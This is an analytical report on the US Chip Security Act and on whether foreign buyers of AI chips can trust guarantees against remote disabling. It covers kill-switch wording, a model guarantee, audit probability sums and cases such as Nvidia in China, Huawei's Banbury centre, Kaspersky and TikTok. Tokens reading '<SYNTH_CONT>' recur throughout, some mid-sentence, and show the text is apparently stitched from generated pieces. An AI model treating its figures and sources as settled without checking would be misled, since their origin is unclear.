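A statute is harder to undo than a regulation, because Congress has to pass another statute to repeal it. The bill buyers hear most about is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in the House in May 2025. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces that version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Huizenga then offered a longer version, dated 28 June, as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In all three versions, "the Secretary" is the Secretary of Commerce.

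| Point | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Fit chips with location verification before export, within 180 days | Secure exported chips with a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion, within one year |
| Disabling | No clause on kill switches, and an order to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips | A clause on kill switches, and no such study |
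| Reports to the government | By the exporter, on credible information about diversion or tampering | By rule, possibly whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Who must supply location records | Holders of an export licence or other authorisation | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight or distribution |
| Later mechanisms | The Secretary "shall" require those judged appropriate | The Secretary "may" require them |
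| Waiver | None | If several conditions on competitiveness and national security are met |

Many of the changes loosen the bill. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who advocates stricter AI controls and disclaims legal experience, attributes the longer deadlines to industry pressure. The wording softened further after the committee vote. In the March text that Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to report failed checks, but by June it "may include" one.

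The June text leaves the method open, so the Secretary could accept on-site audits, timed location checks or other convincing evidence. The Secretary could also accept a periodic attestation that all chips are accounted for, if a company headquartered in the United States or its subsidiary keeps secure control of the chips, their operation and their repair. American cloud providers could easily use this option. But the cloud company in the example would have to give an American firm that control, which its own government might consider worse than a location check.

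The requirement applies when chips are exported, re-exported or transferred within a country. If Congress passed the bill in late December 2026, the Secretary would have to send Congress a report by about July 2027, propose rules by September and issue a final rule by December. The requirement would apparently not cover chips delivered before the final rule unless someone later re-exported or transferred them. The Secretary could still ask about those chips, because the record-keeping powers also cover chips already exported.

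### Why "construed to direct" is not a ban

The most important clause for buyers states that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" take certain actions, the first of which is requiring mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing stops or slows a chip outside a permitted area.

The clause governs what the section orders the Secretary to do, so nobody could cite this section to sue the department for failing to require kill switches. But under the section the Secretary "may" require later mechanisms, which is a permission and not an order. A future Secretary could argue that a clause about orders leaves this discretion untouched.

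The clause also applies only to "this section". Commerce can already attach conditions to export licences under the 2018 statute, and the same list provides that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to limit enforcement authority under other laws. That wording is awkward, but it is evidently meant to preserve existing powers. The clause does not address vendors either, so NVIDIA could add an off-switch on its own.

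CAIS Action Fund nevertheless maintains that the bill "explicitly forbids" and "bans" kill switches. It made this claim about an earlier draft, which may have been worded slightly differently, but as proof it quotes a phrase that the bill may not be construed as requiring such mechanisms, which does not forbid them. Supporters could argue more convincingly that the clause would do almost nothing if it left the Secretary free to demand kill switches under this section. Courts try to avoid reading a provision that way, so a judge might well conclude that Congress meant to exclude kill switches. That argument would restrain the Secretary only under this section, and only if a judge agreed to hear the case.

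Congress has written firmer limits before. The law on emergency economic powers provides that the president's power "does not include the authority to regulate or prohibit" trade in films, publications and other informational materials. In September 2020 a federal judge relied on that limit to block the Trump administration's ban on new TikTok downloads, hours before it was due to take effect. An equivalent clause for chips would bar the Secretary from requiring or requesting, under any law, a mechanism that can disable an exported chip.

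### Records, privacy laws and waivers

CAIS Action Fund also argues that location data would stay with companies unless they had credible evidence of diversion. This fits the 2025 reporting duty better than the June amendment, under which a failed check could itself trigger a report after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The US government might then list a chip as unaccounted for when its server had burnt out in the cloud company's data centre.

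All versions also allow the Secretary to keep a central register of the location and current end-user of every covered chip. In June the list of people who must supply this information grew from licence holders to almost everyone in the supply chain. The amendment does not define "end-user", so a buyer cannot be sure whether it means the cloud company or the customers who rent from it. It also sets no date for deleting entries. It extends to the new rules an existing provision that protects companies' information from public disclosure, but this does not stop US agencies from using the register themselves. Rehman wants to make the register compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty, but a defence ministry that buys chips through a reseller would oppose that.

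For countries with data-protection or data-localisation laws, the Secretary must "propose and clarify" how the rules would apply, allowing flexibility where those laws require it. This duty concerns the proposed rules and does not exempt anyone or make foreign law prevail in a conflict. In the European Union, Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts compliance with foreign orders for personal data that are not based on an international agreement. A chip's serial number is rarely personal data, but a record of its users might be. An operator subject to both laws could face a European fine for reporting and an American penalty for refusing, since any violation of the section would count as a violation of the main export statute.

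The waiver offers the buyer little protection. The Secretary could suspend any of the requirements after deciding that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with US national security, and that existing powers have not dealt with foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would receive 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Harm to the buyer is not a ground for a waiver, and the buyer has no right to apply for one.

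A provision that lets mechanisms vary "by geographical region and by party" is more useful, because a government on good terms with Washington could use it to negotiate lighter checks. But the Secretary would set the differences based partly on foreign policy, so a country that fell out of favour could face stricter checks on the chips in its next order. He could also name any additional country as a "destination of concern".

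The June text gives a foreign buyer no right to sue, and it carries over the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. If the Secretary read the kill-switch clause narrowly, NVIDIA might be able to sue, but the cloud company would probably have to ask its government to complain.

### Where the bill stands, and what Foster wants next

As of 4 December 2026, nobody outside the negotiations knew the final wording. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July and that the Senate had failed to open debate on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee had sent its bill, S. 4784, to the full chamber in June. News outlets disagree about whether that bill contains the chip provisions. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the Senate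 version already included the Chip Security Act, but two days later Newsroom America listed the Act among three bills being considered for inclusion.

Both chambers have to pass the same compromise text before it goes to the president. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. The administration had worked with lawmakers on the measures without endorsing them. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it because he wants the money it provides. If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take their seats on 3 January, it lapses and its sponsors must start again.

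A buyer reading the final text should first check the verb in the kill-switch clause, then whether the register is still there. Later bills matter too, because Representative Foster, this bill's cosponsor, plans to propose a stricter one next year. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site drawing on his interview with MIT Technology Review. In 2025 he already wanted chips that would not start up without a proper export licence, Tom's Hardware reported.

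Foster's plan would create an expiring licence, which would work as a kill switch if renewal were refused. Nothing in the Chip Security Act could prevent it, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The Democrats will control the House from January, which improves his chances of a hearing, but the plan would still need to pass the Senate and get a president's signature.

### An agreement between states

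A buyer state can ask the United States for an international agreement. The president can conclude an executive agreement without the Senate's consent, and a successor can usually end it just as easily. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. A later statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts, and many treaties have no effect there until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

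The buyer state could sue for a breach, but the cloud company usually could not. The agreement would determine where the state could sue, since the United States no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In 2018 Iran sued there under a 1955 friendship treaty over renewed American sanctions. That October the court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to several kinds of trade, including spare parts and repairs needed for the safety of civil aircraft. The United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

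An agreement therefore works best if each side has something to withhold. The buyer state could admit American inspectors for as long as the chips keep receiving updates, and bar them, without going to court, if the updates stop. The United States would then be unable to inspect 10,000 chips just when it had most reason to. That prospect would make officials hesitate to cut off the chips over a minor dispute, but it would hardly deter them in a war.

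### A model guarantee

A strong guarantee would combine a contract, a statute and an agreement between the two governments, because each covers a gap in the others. The guarantee for the cloud company's 10,000 chips might read as follows.

1. Disabling means any act or failure to act, by NVIDIA or the United States, that stops a chip, slows it below 90% of its tested speed or makes it fail attestation without the owner's written consent. A licence renewal more than ten days late counts as disabling. So does a security fix that NVIDIA gives other customers but withholds from the owner for 30 days.
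2. NVIDIA will not disable the chips or help anyone else do so. The United States will not order it, request it or make an export licence depend on it, under any law.
3. The only exception covers individual chips that the tribunal in clause 9 finds outside the agreed site without permission. The tribunal decides within 30 days, and all other chips keep running.
4. Once a week each chip sends its identity and a signed answer to a location check. NVIDIA collects nothing else, and everyone who receives the answers deletes them after 90 days unless the tribunal is examining a case.
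5. NVIDIA supplies security fixes for five years, separately from new functions, and shows auditors the source code first. The owner may refuse any update, and NVIDIA goes on vouching for the previous version for at least 90 days.
6. If the chips need licences, a third party outside the United States holds three years of them from the day of delivery. It releases a month's supply whenever a renewal is ten days late.
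7. NVIDIA tells the owner within 24 hours about any government order affecting the chips, unless the law forbids it. It asks a court to suspend the order and does not act on it before the legal deadline.
8. For each day a chip stands disabled, for any reason outside clause 3, a bank outside the United States pays the owner $19.20 from money NVIDIA has deposited. After 180 days it pays the chip's remaining value instead. The owner does not have to prove who was at fault.
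9. An arbitration tribunal in a third country hears claims by the owner and the buyer state against NVIDIA and the United States. Both accept its awards, and the United States gives up its immunity for these claims.
10. The owner admits inspectors at 48 hours' notice, does not tamper with the location check and reports moved or broken chips within a week. If it breaks these duties, it loses the payments for the chips concerned.
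11. The guarantee takes effect once Congress has enacted clauses 2, 3 and 9. If the United States later repeals them, clause 8 still applies and American inspections end.

Clause 1 is broad because narrow definitions would let a supplier truthfully claim compliance and still leave its customer unable to use the chips. Clause 8 provides most of the protection because payment is due when a chip stops, and a secret order cannot block the payment. If all 10,000 chips stopped for 180 days, the owner would receive about $34.6 million. The bank should have little business in the United States, because otherwise the government that stopped the chips could deter it from paying.

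American negotiators would object most to clauses 2 and 6. They would want an exception for war or national emergency, and presidents declare national emergencies even to impose ordinary sanctions. A workable compromise would let the United States invoke an emergency but leave the payments and the licence reserve in force, so that it could break the promise with consequences known in advance. The negotiators could also ask for a shorter reserve, which would be worth less to a smuggler.

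The cloud company could already ask NVIDIA for clauses 4, 5, 7 and 8 in an ordinary contract, but a $300 million order may not give it enough bargaining power to get them. Several buyer states purchasing together would have more. They need Congress for clause 2. Its negotiators could start this month by replacing "construed to direct the Secretary to" with "the Secretary shall not" in the line on kill switches.

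## Whether distrustful governments have believed such guarantees

Even with a signed contract, a clean audit report and a supporting statute, a government that buys AI chips may suspect that they will stop working in a crisis. It has reason to believe a guarantee if the guarantor cannot break it, if others would notice a breach, or if the guarantor would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

### What makes a promise believable

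Some promises are credible because they are impossible to break, so a buyer who has checked the arrangement does not need to trust anyone's intentions. For example, NVIDIA cannot hand over telemetry that never left the customer's building, and the United States cannot stop a chip by withholding licences if the owner already has three years of them.

A public log of firmware updates makes a breach of the guarantee visible, but this deters only a guarantor that fears the reaction. The consequences a guarantor would face therefore matter most where a breach is still possible.

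Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to convince other states. They can tie their hands with a public commitment, so that their own citizens will punish them if they back down. Or they can sink costs by taking an expensive step in advance, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He conceded that real leaders do not always behave this way. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested the idea in a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament. Both kinds of signal influenced how the members judged a country's resolve.

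Both works concern a state's resolve in foreign policy, but the distinction also applies to chips. The deposit in the model guarantee ties NVIDIA's hands, because the company loses the money if the chips stop. A centre where customers can inspect source code is a sunk cost, since NVIDIA pays for it whether or not it keeps its promise. That spending is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest vendor would not pay. If a $10 million centre secured a $300 million order, an honest and a dishonest vendor would both build it.

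Domestic opinion may not restrain a president either. Voters who would punish a leader for backing down from a threat might approve of one who switched off a rival's data centres. Any deterrent would have to come from abroad, mainly from other customers who concluded that their own chips could be disabled next.

*International Institutions* (Martin 2010) describes two ways such institutions might influence states, by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. An agreement on chips could have some value as a signal even if it created little commitment. For example, a president who spent months persuading Congress to ban kill switches would show that he valued the buyer's trust.

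### How far a clean audit should move suspicion

Suppose the buyer state thinks there is a 20% chance that its chips contain a hidden switch. Its auditors use methods that would find such a switch 60% of the time, and they find nothing. In 100 cases with these odds, 20 would involve a switch, and the auditors would miss 8 of them. The other 80 have no switch to find, so 88 cases would produce a clean report, and 8 of those would involve a switch. The state's suspicion should therefore fall from 20% to 8/88, or about 9%.

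A government that starts at 60% gets the same report in 24 situations with a switch and 40 without. Its suspicion falls to 24/64, or about 38%. In general, if p is the suspicion beforehand and d the chance of detection, the suspicion after a clean report is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

which assumes that the auditors never report a switch that does not exist.

The audit provides little evidence about later updates. The last column of this table adds 20 unreviewed updates, about five years' worth at the earlier rate of four a year, and assumes each has a 1% chance of introducing a switch.

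| Suspicion at the start | After one clean audit | After two independent clean audits | After one clean audit and 20 unreviewed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 20% | 9% | 4% | 26% |
| 60% | 38% | 19% | 49% |
| 90% | 78% | 59% | 82% |

The government that started at 20% ends up more suspicious than before the audit. If its auditors also checked every update with the same 60% chance of detection, its estimate after five years would be about 16%. The 1% is illustrative, and a rival of the United States would probably choose a higher number.

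A distrustful government may also doubt the 60% chance of detection, suspecting that the vendor gave the auditors a chip without the switch or hid the switch where their microscopes could not see it. If it puts the chance of detection at 20%, an audit that finds nothing lowers its suspicion only from 60% to about 55%. The figures for two independent audits are also optimistic, because teams with the same training and tools tend to miss the same things.

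### The H20 and H200 in China

The most important test so far began on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip. The Trump administration had lifted its block on H20 sales about two weeks earlier (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

The regulator cited American AI experts' claims about remote shutdown but did not name the experts, as heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* points out. It also mentioned US lawmakers who wanted tracking features on exported chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), which translates the notice, presents these American plans as the regulator's main reason for acting. A week before the notice, the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location verification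 for advanced chips. Proposals in Washington therefore gave the Chinese government grounds for suspicion before anyone had shown that the H20 contained a kill switch.

The regulator had asked for supporting documents, and Nvidia may have supplied some privately. Publicly, it offered a denial and its blog post opposing kill switches. The post recommends "independent validation" as part of good product security but does not invite a Chinese inspection. A vendor can easily issue a denial like this whether or not it is true.

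A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but Geopolitechs saw it as a possible first step towards a formal cybersecurity review, such as the one the American memory-chip maker Micron failed in May 2023. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them.

China acted less formally on the H20. Officials sent companies notices discouraging its use, most strongly for government and national security work, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the regulator told companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The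 next month Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had dropped from 95% to zero.

Much the same happened with the H200, a more powerful chip. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and the Commerce Department wrote the conditions into a rule the following month. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Washington charged a 25% tariff on the way. The test was meant to verify performance and security, but sending every chip through the United States first would hardly reassure a buyer who fears tampering.

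Chinese authorities began steering companies away from the H200 in January 2026, the lawyer Chandy Ye told AFP (TV3, *„Nvidia“ stabdo lustų tiekimą Kinijai*). Beijing relaxed somewhat in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to two unnamed Reuters sources (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

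Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia's expected revenue from licensed data-centre chips in China is therefore back to about zero, after one quarter of substantial sales.

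### Why Beijing said no

Fear of a hidden off switch is only one possible explanation, and a guarantee would be less likely to change Beijing's mind if one of the others is correct.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of tracking or shutdown | Warnings were strongest for government and security work | Beijing let several internet companies take about 10,000 H200s each |
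| Support for Chinese chips | Officials reportedly wanted domestic processors for running models and allowed some H200s for training | Import limits also slow Chinese AI companies that need the chips |
| US restrictions | Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and put a cap, a test and a tariff on the H200 | About 600,000 H200s reached Hong Kong and got no further |
| Bargaining | The summons followed trade talks in Stockholm by a few days | Pressure on buyers continued for more than a year |

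Support for the domestic industry fits the pattern best. CNA cites a July report in The Information that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, while companies were to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Chinese alternatives have yet to match the H200, and the gap matters most in training. A government that mainly feared a hidden switch would have no obvious reason to treat the two uses differently, since a switch could interrupt training as easily as inference. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) also links the September order to Beijing's efforts to promote chips by companies such as Huawei and Cambricon.

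Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about Nvidia's H20 chip rose sharply after two members of Trump's cabinet called it outdated and said that selling it could help curb Huawei's growth in China.

The timing offers some evidence that Beijing was bargaining. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, a commentator's newsletter, pointed out that the summons closely followed the Stockholm talks, and the September order came days after Beijing had found Nvidia in breach of its antitrust law. Huang said that China and the United States had "larger agendas to work out", according to ICT Business' *China Ordered Domestic Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chips*. However, governments usually lift restrictions imposed for bargaining once they win a concession, and Beijing kept limiting imports after Washington had approved the H200.

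US policy matters most for the last step, because Nvidia, rather than China, announced the end of shipments. But The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), citing TechCrunch, quotes CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise as saying China had largely refused deliveries before then.

However, security and industrial policy overlap. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate back doors and suggested using domestic chips and operating systems in the most confidential positions. A perfect audit of the H20 would have settled the regulator's stated question but left China as dependent on American supplies as before.

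Chinese companies judged the risk differently from their government. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was offered in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. That was three times the price a year earlier and over $110,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server. Buyers who use such channels get no guarantee and can expect the issuing state to look for their chips.

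Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). When Washington restricted this leasing in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the new rule "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Companies weigh the risk of a shutdown against the risk of falling behind their competitors, whereas a ministry of state security sees a weapon that an adversary could use, and does not bear the consequences of slower chips.

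### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Western governments have faced the same problem from the buyer's side with Chinese and Russian suppliers, three of which offered far more than a denial. Huawei, which sold telecoms equipment to British networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury in 2010. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but its British staff held government security clearances. They read source code, tested equipment and reported problems to the networks and to British intelligence. From 2014, an oversight board with members from the government, the networks and Huawei checked whether the centre was independent enough and published annual reports.

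In 2019 the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term. The engineers had found poorly written software, including 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption library in one product. The centre also struggled for years to confirm that the code it read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's builds were not reproducible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

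In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G networks and to limit it to 35% of the rest. The inspections helped to justify this partial trust, but the policy lasted less than six months. In May the United States stopped Huawei from obtaining chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products with unfamiliar parts, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing their security. In July ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and gave network operators until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had.

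The audit's findings therefore shaped the limits on Huawei, but a decision by the American government led to the company's removal. Washington and members of Britain's governing party who distrusted Beijing also pressed for removal. Huawei had nonetheless sold to Britain under inspection for about a decade, which is longer than the working life of an AI chip.

### Kaspersky's transparency centres

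The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky began its transparency programme in October 2017, a month after the US government had ordered federal agencies to remove its software. It opened a centre in Zurich in 2018 and later others, including in Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Visitors could review source code, past updates and threat-detection rules, and could compile the code to compare it with the released product. The company also moved the storage and processing of European customers' suspicious files to Switzerland.

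In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States and, from the end of September, from updating it. The department argued that the Russian government could compel Kaspersky to act, that antivirus software has broad access to a computer, and that Kaspersky could install malicious code through updates or withhold them. Kaspersky had proposed that a trusted third party verify its products, but the department found none of the company's proposals sufficient. Kaspersky complained that the decision was based on the political climate and theoretical concerns rather than on an evaluation of its products.

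That complaint is a largely accurate description of the ban, which rested on Russia's power over the company rather than on malicious code found by inspecting its products. A centre in Zurich could not change where Kaspersky's managers and programmers lived. Germany's cybersecurity agency had reasoned similarly when it warned against the software in March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

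Shortly before the update ban took effect, Kaspersky's software on many American computers removed itself and installed a different product, UltraAV, to keep customers protected. Kaspersky had announced that it would transfer its customers, but many were surprised to find a program they had not chosen. The switch showed how much a supplier can do through an update that no outsider reviews first, even to customers who were content with every earlier version.

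### TikTok's Project Texas

The video app TikTok offered the most extensive guarantees. It designed Project Texas to answer fears that its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, could give Beijing data on Americans or manipulate what they saw. TikTok said it had spent about $1.5 billion on the project. A separate American subsidiary would control US user data, stored on servers run by Oracle, an American software company. Oracle would also inspect the source code and build the app from it. A 2022 draft agreement would have let the US government shut TikTok down in the United States if the company broke certain terms.

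American officials did not accept it. They told a court that the source code had about 2 billion lines and that Oracle expected to need three years to review it, while ByteDance's engineers kept changing it. At the reading speed assumed earlier for firmware, 500 lines a day, a single pass would take about 18,000 person-years. ByteDance was also harder to trust because it had admitted in 2022 that employees had improperly obtained data on American journalists.

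Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Since January 2026, a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors has run the US business, and ByteDance holds just under 20% of the venture. The technical findings mattered because officials cited the size of the code to argue that nobody could supervise it. But the code needed supervision because China had legal power over ByteDance, and lawmakers settled the dispute by requiring a change of owner.

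In Fearon's terms, the $1.5 billion was a sunk cost. It showed how badly TikTok wanted to stay in the American market, which nobody had doubted, but not what ByteDance would do if Beijing gave it an order. A vendor that spent the same sum on audits of its chips would have the same trouble convincing Beijing. Unlike TikTok, Nvidia could not address the distrust by selling control of its Chinese business, because the firmware signing key would still be in the United States.

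### Partners and non-aligned buyers

Most prospective buyers of governed chips are not US rivals, and they have reacted less sharply. European officials have complained more about access than about tracking. When the Biden administration's tier system left several EU members with limited access in January 2025, two members of the European Commission said the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. In a joint statement with Washington that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of them and planned to align its technology security requirements with American ones. European governments also pay for European processors and cloud services because they worry about depending on the United States, and the F-35 dispute and the loss of an ICC official's Microsoft account added to that worry.

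The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have accepted closer supervision in return for chips. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, began removing Chinese equipment in 2023, and its 2024 partnership with Microsoft came with a security agreement developed in consultation with the US and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, subject to security and reporting requirements. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia publicly demanded a guarantee against remote disabling as a condition of buying.

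Malaysia is the most informative case because it tries to stay on good terms with both powers. Its trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked it to closely monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. In July, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for anyone exporting or transhipping American AI chips. In November 2026, the trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under these rules the information goes first to Malaysian officials, who can decide what to pass on. A buyer state may object less to tracking if it does the monitoring itself.

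Malaysia faced new restrictions despite this cooperation. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American companies. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chips sent to the United Arab Emirates also need licences unless only preapproved entities take part. Under the same rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to receive such chips if it gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s at full power.

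Companies that rent out chips have complained mainly about lost customers. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and quotes the reaction "It will definitely hurt business". A location signal matters little to a provider that may lose half its tenants. The American supplier with a Malaysian hub also had a commercial reason to welcome Fleet Intelligence, which might help customers get approval.

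No published survey seems to have asked partner governments or data-centre operators about chip tracking. General polls give a rough idea of how much trust there is. In a Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% had confidence in Trump's handling of world affairs. The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveyed about 2,000 Southeast Asian officials, academics and business people that year. If their region had to side with one power, 52% would have chosen the United States and 48% China, but about seven in ten Malaysian and Indonesian respondents chose China. These polls measure attitudes to governments and may be a poor guide to what a data-centre manager will buy.

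### The case for partial trust

A partner can have reason to buy chips without being certain that they lack a hidden switch, as long as the expected loss is smaller than the advantage of buying them. The government in the earlier example put the chance of a switch at 20% at the start, and at about 26% after one clean audit and 20 unreviewed updates. If it also sees a 5% chance that Washington would use a switch against it within five years, the chance that a switch exists and is used is about 1.3%. If the cloud company would then lose the whole $300 million it paid for its 10,000 chips, the expected loss is about $3.8 million. A 2% advantage over the next-best supplier would outweigh that loss.

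A rival that initially saw a 60% chance that the chips contained a switch would put it at 49% after the same audit and updates. If it also sees a 50% chance that Washington would use a switch, its expected loss is about $73 million, nearly a quarter of the price. One government could therefore reasonably buy the chips and the other refuse, even though both have read the same audit report.

Partners can also compare suppliers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use Huawei's AI chips, then withdrew the remarks the next day. A government that chose those chips would replace American leverage with Chinese leverage, and might anger Washington as well. Partners also have some protection because they are large buyers. If the United States disabled chips in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur, buyers elsewhere would hear of it within days, and Nvidia would lose sales that Washington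 wants it to make. The prospect of lost sales does much less to deter the United States from disabling chips in a rival country that has already stopped buying them.

The argument depends heavily on the 5%, which can change much faster than a data centre can replace its chips. The November rule took effect three days after the Commerce Department released it, and imposed or reimposed a licence requirement for chips in six countries. Averages also understate the harm if one cut-off would stop banks, hospitals and ministries on the same day. A shutdown of a partner's chips would probably come during a wider dispute, when replacements and goodwill were scarce.

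A partner state can limit that harm by using the chips only for work it could do without. Suppose its essential services need the equivalent of 1,000 of the 10,000 chips. If it paid twice the price to get that capacity from an unrelated supplier, or from older machines that it fully controls, it would spend an extra $30 million, or 10% of the original order. The other 9,000 chips could run on the ordinary guarantee, with location checks that the state's own officials read first. Britain tried a similar division with Huawei in January 2020, but it failed because the supplier's parts changed. The state should therefore also decide in advance which event would make it stop buying.
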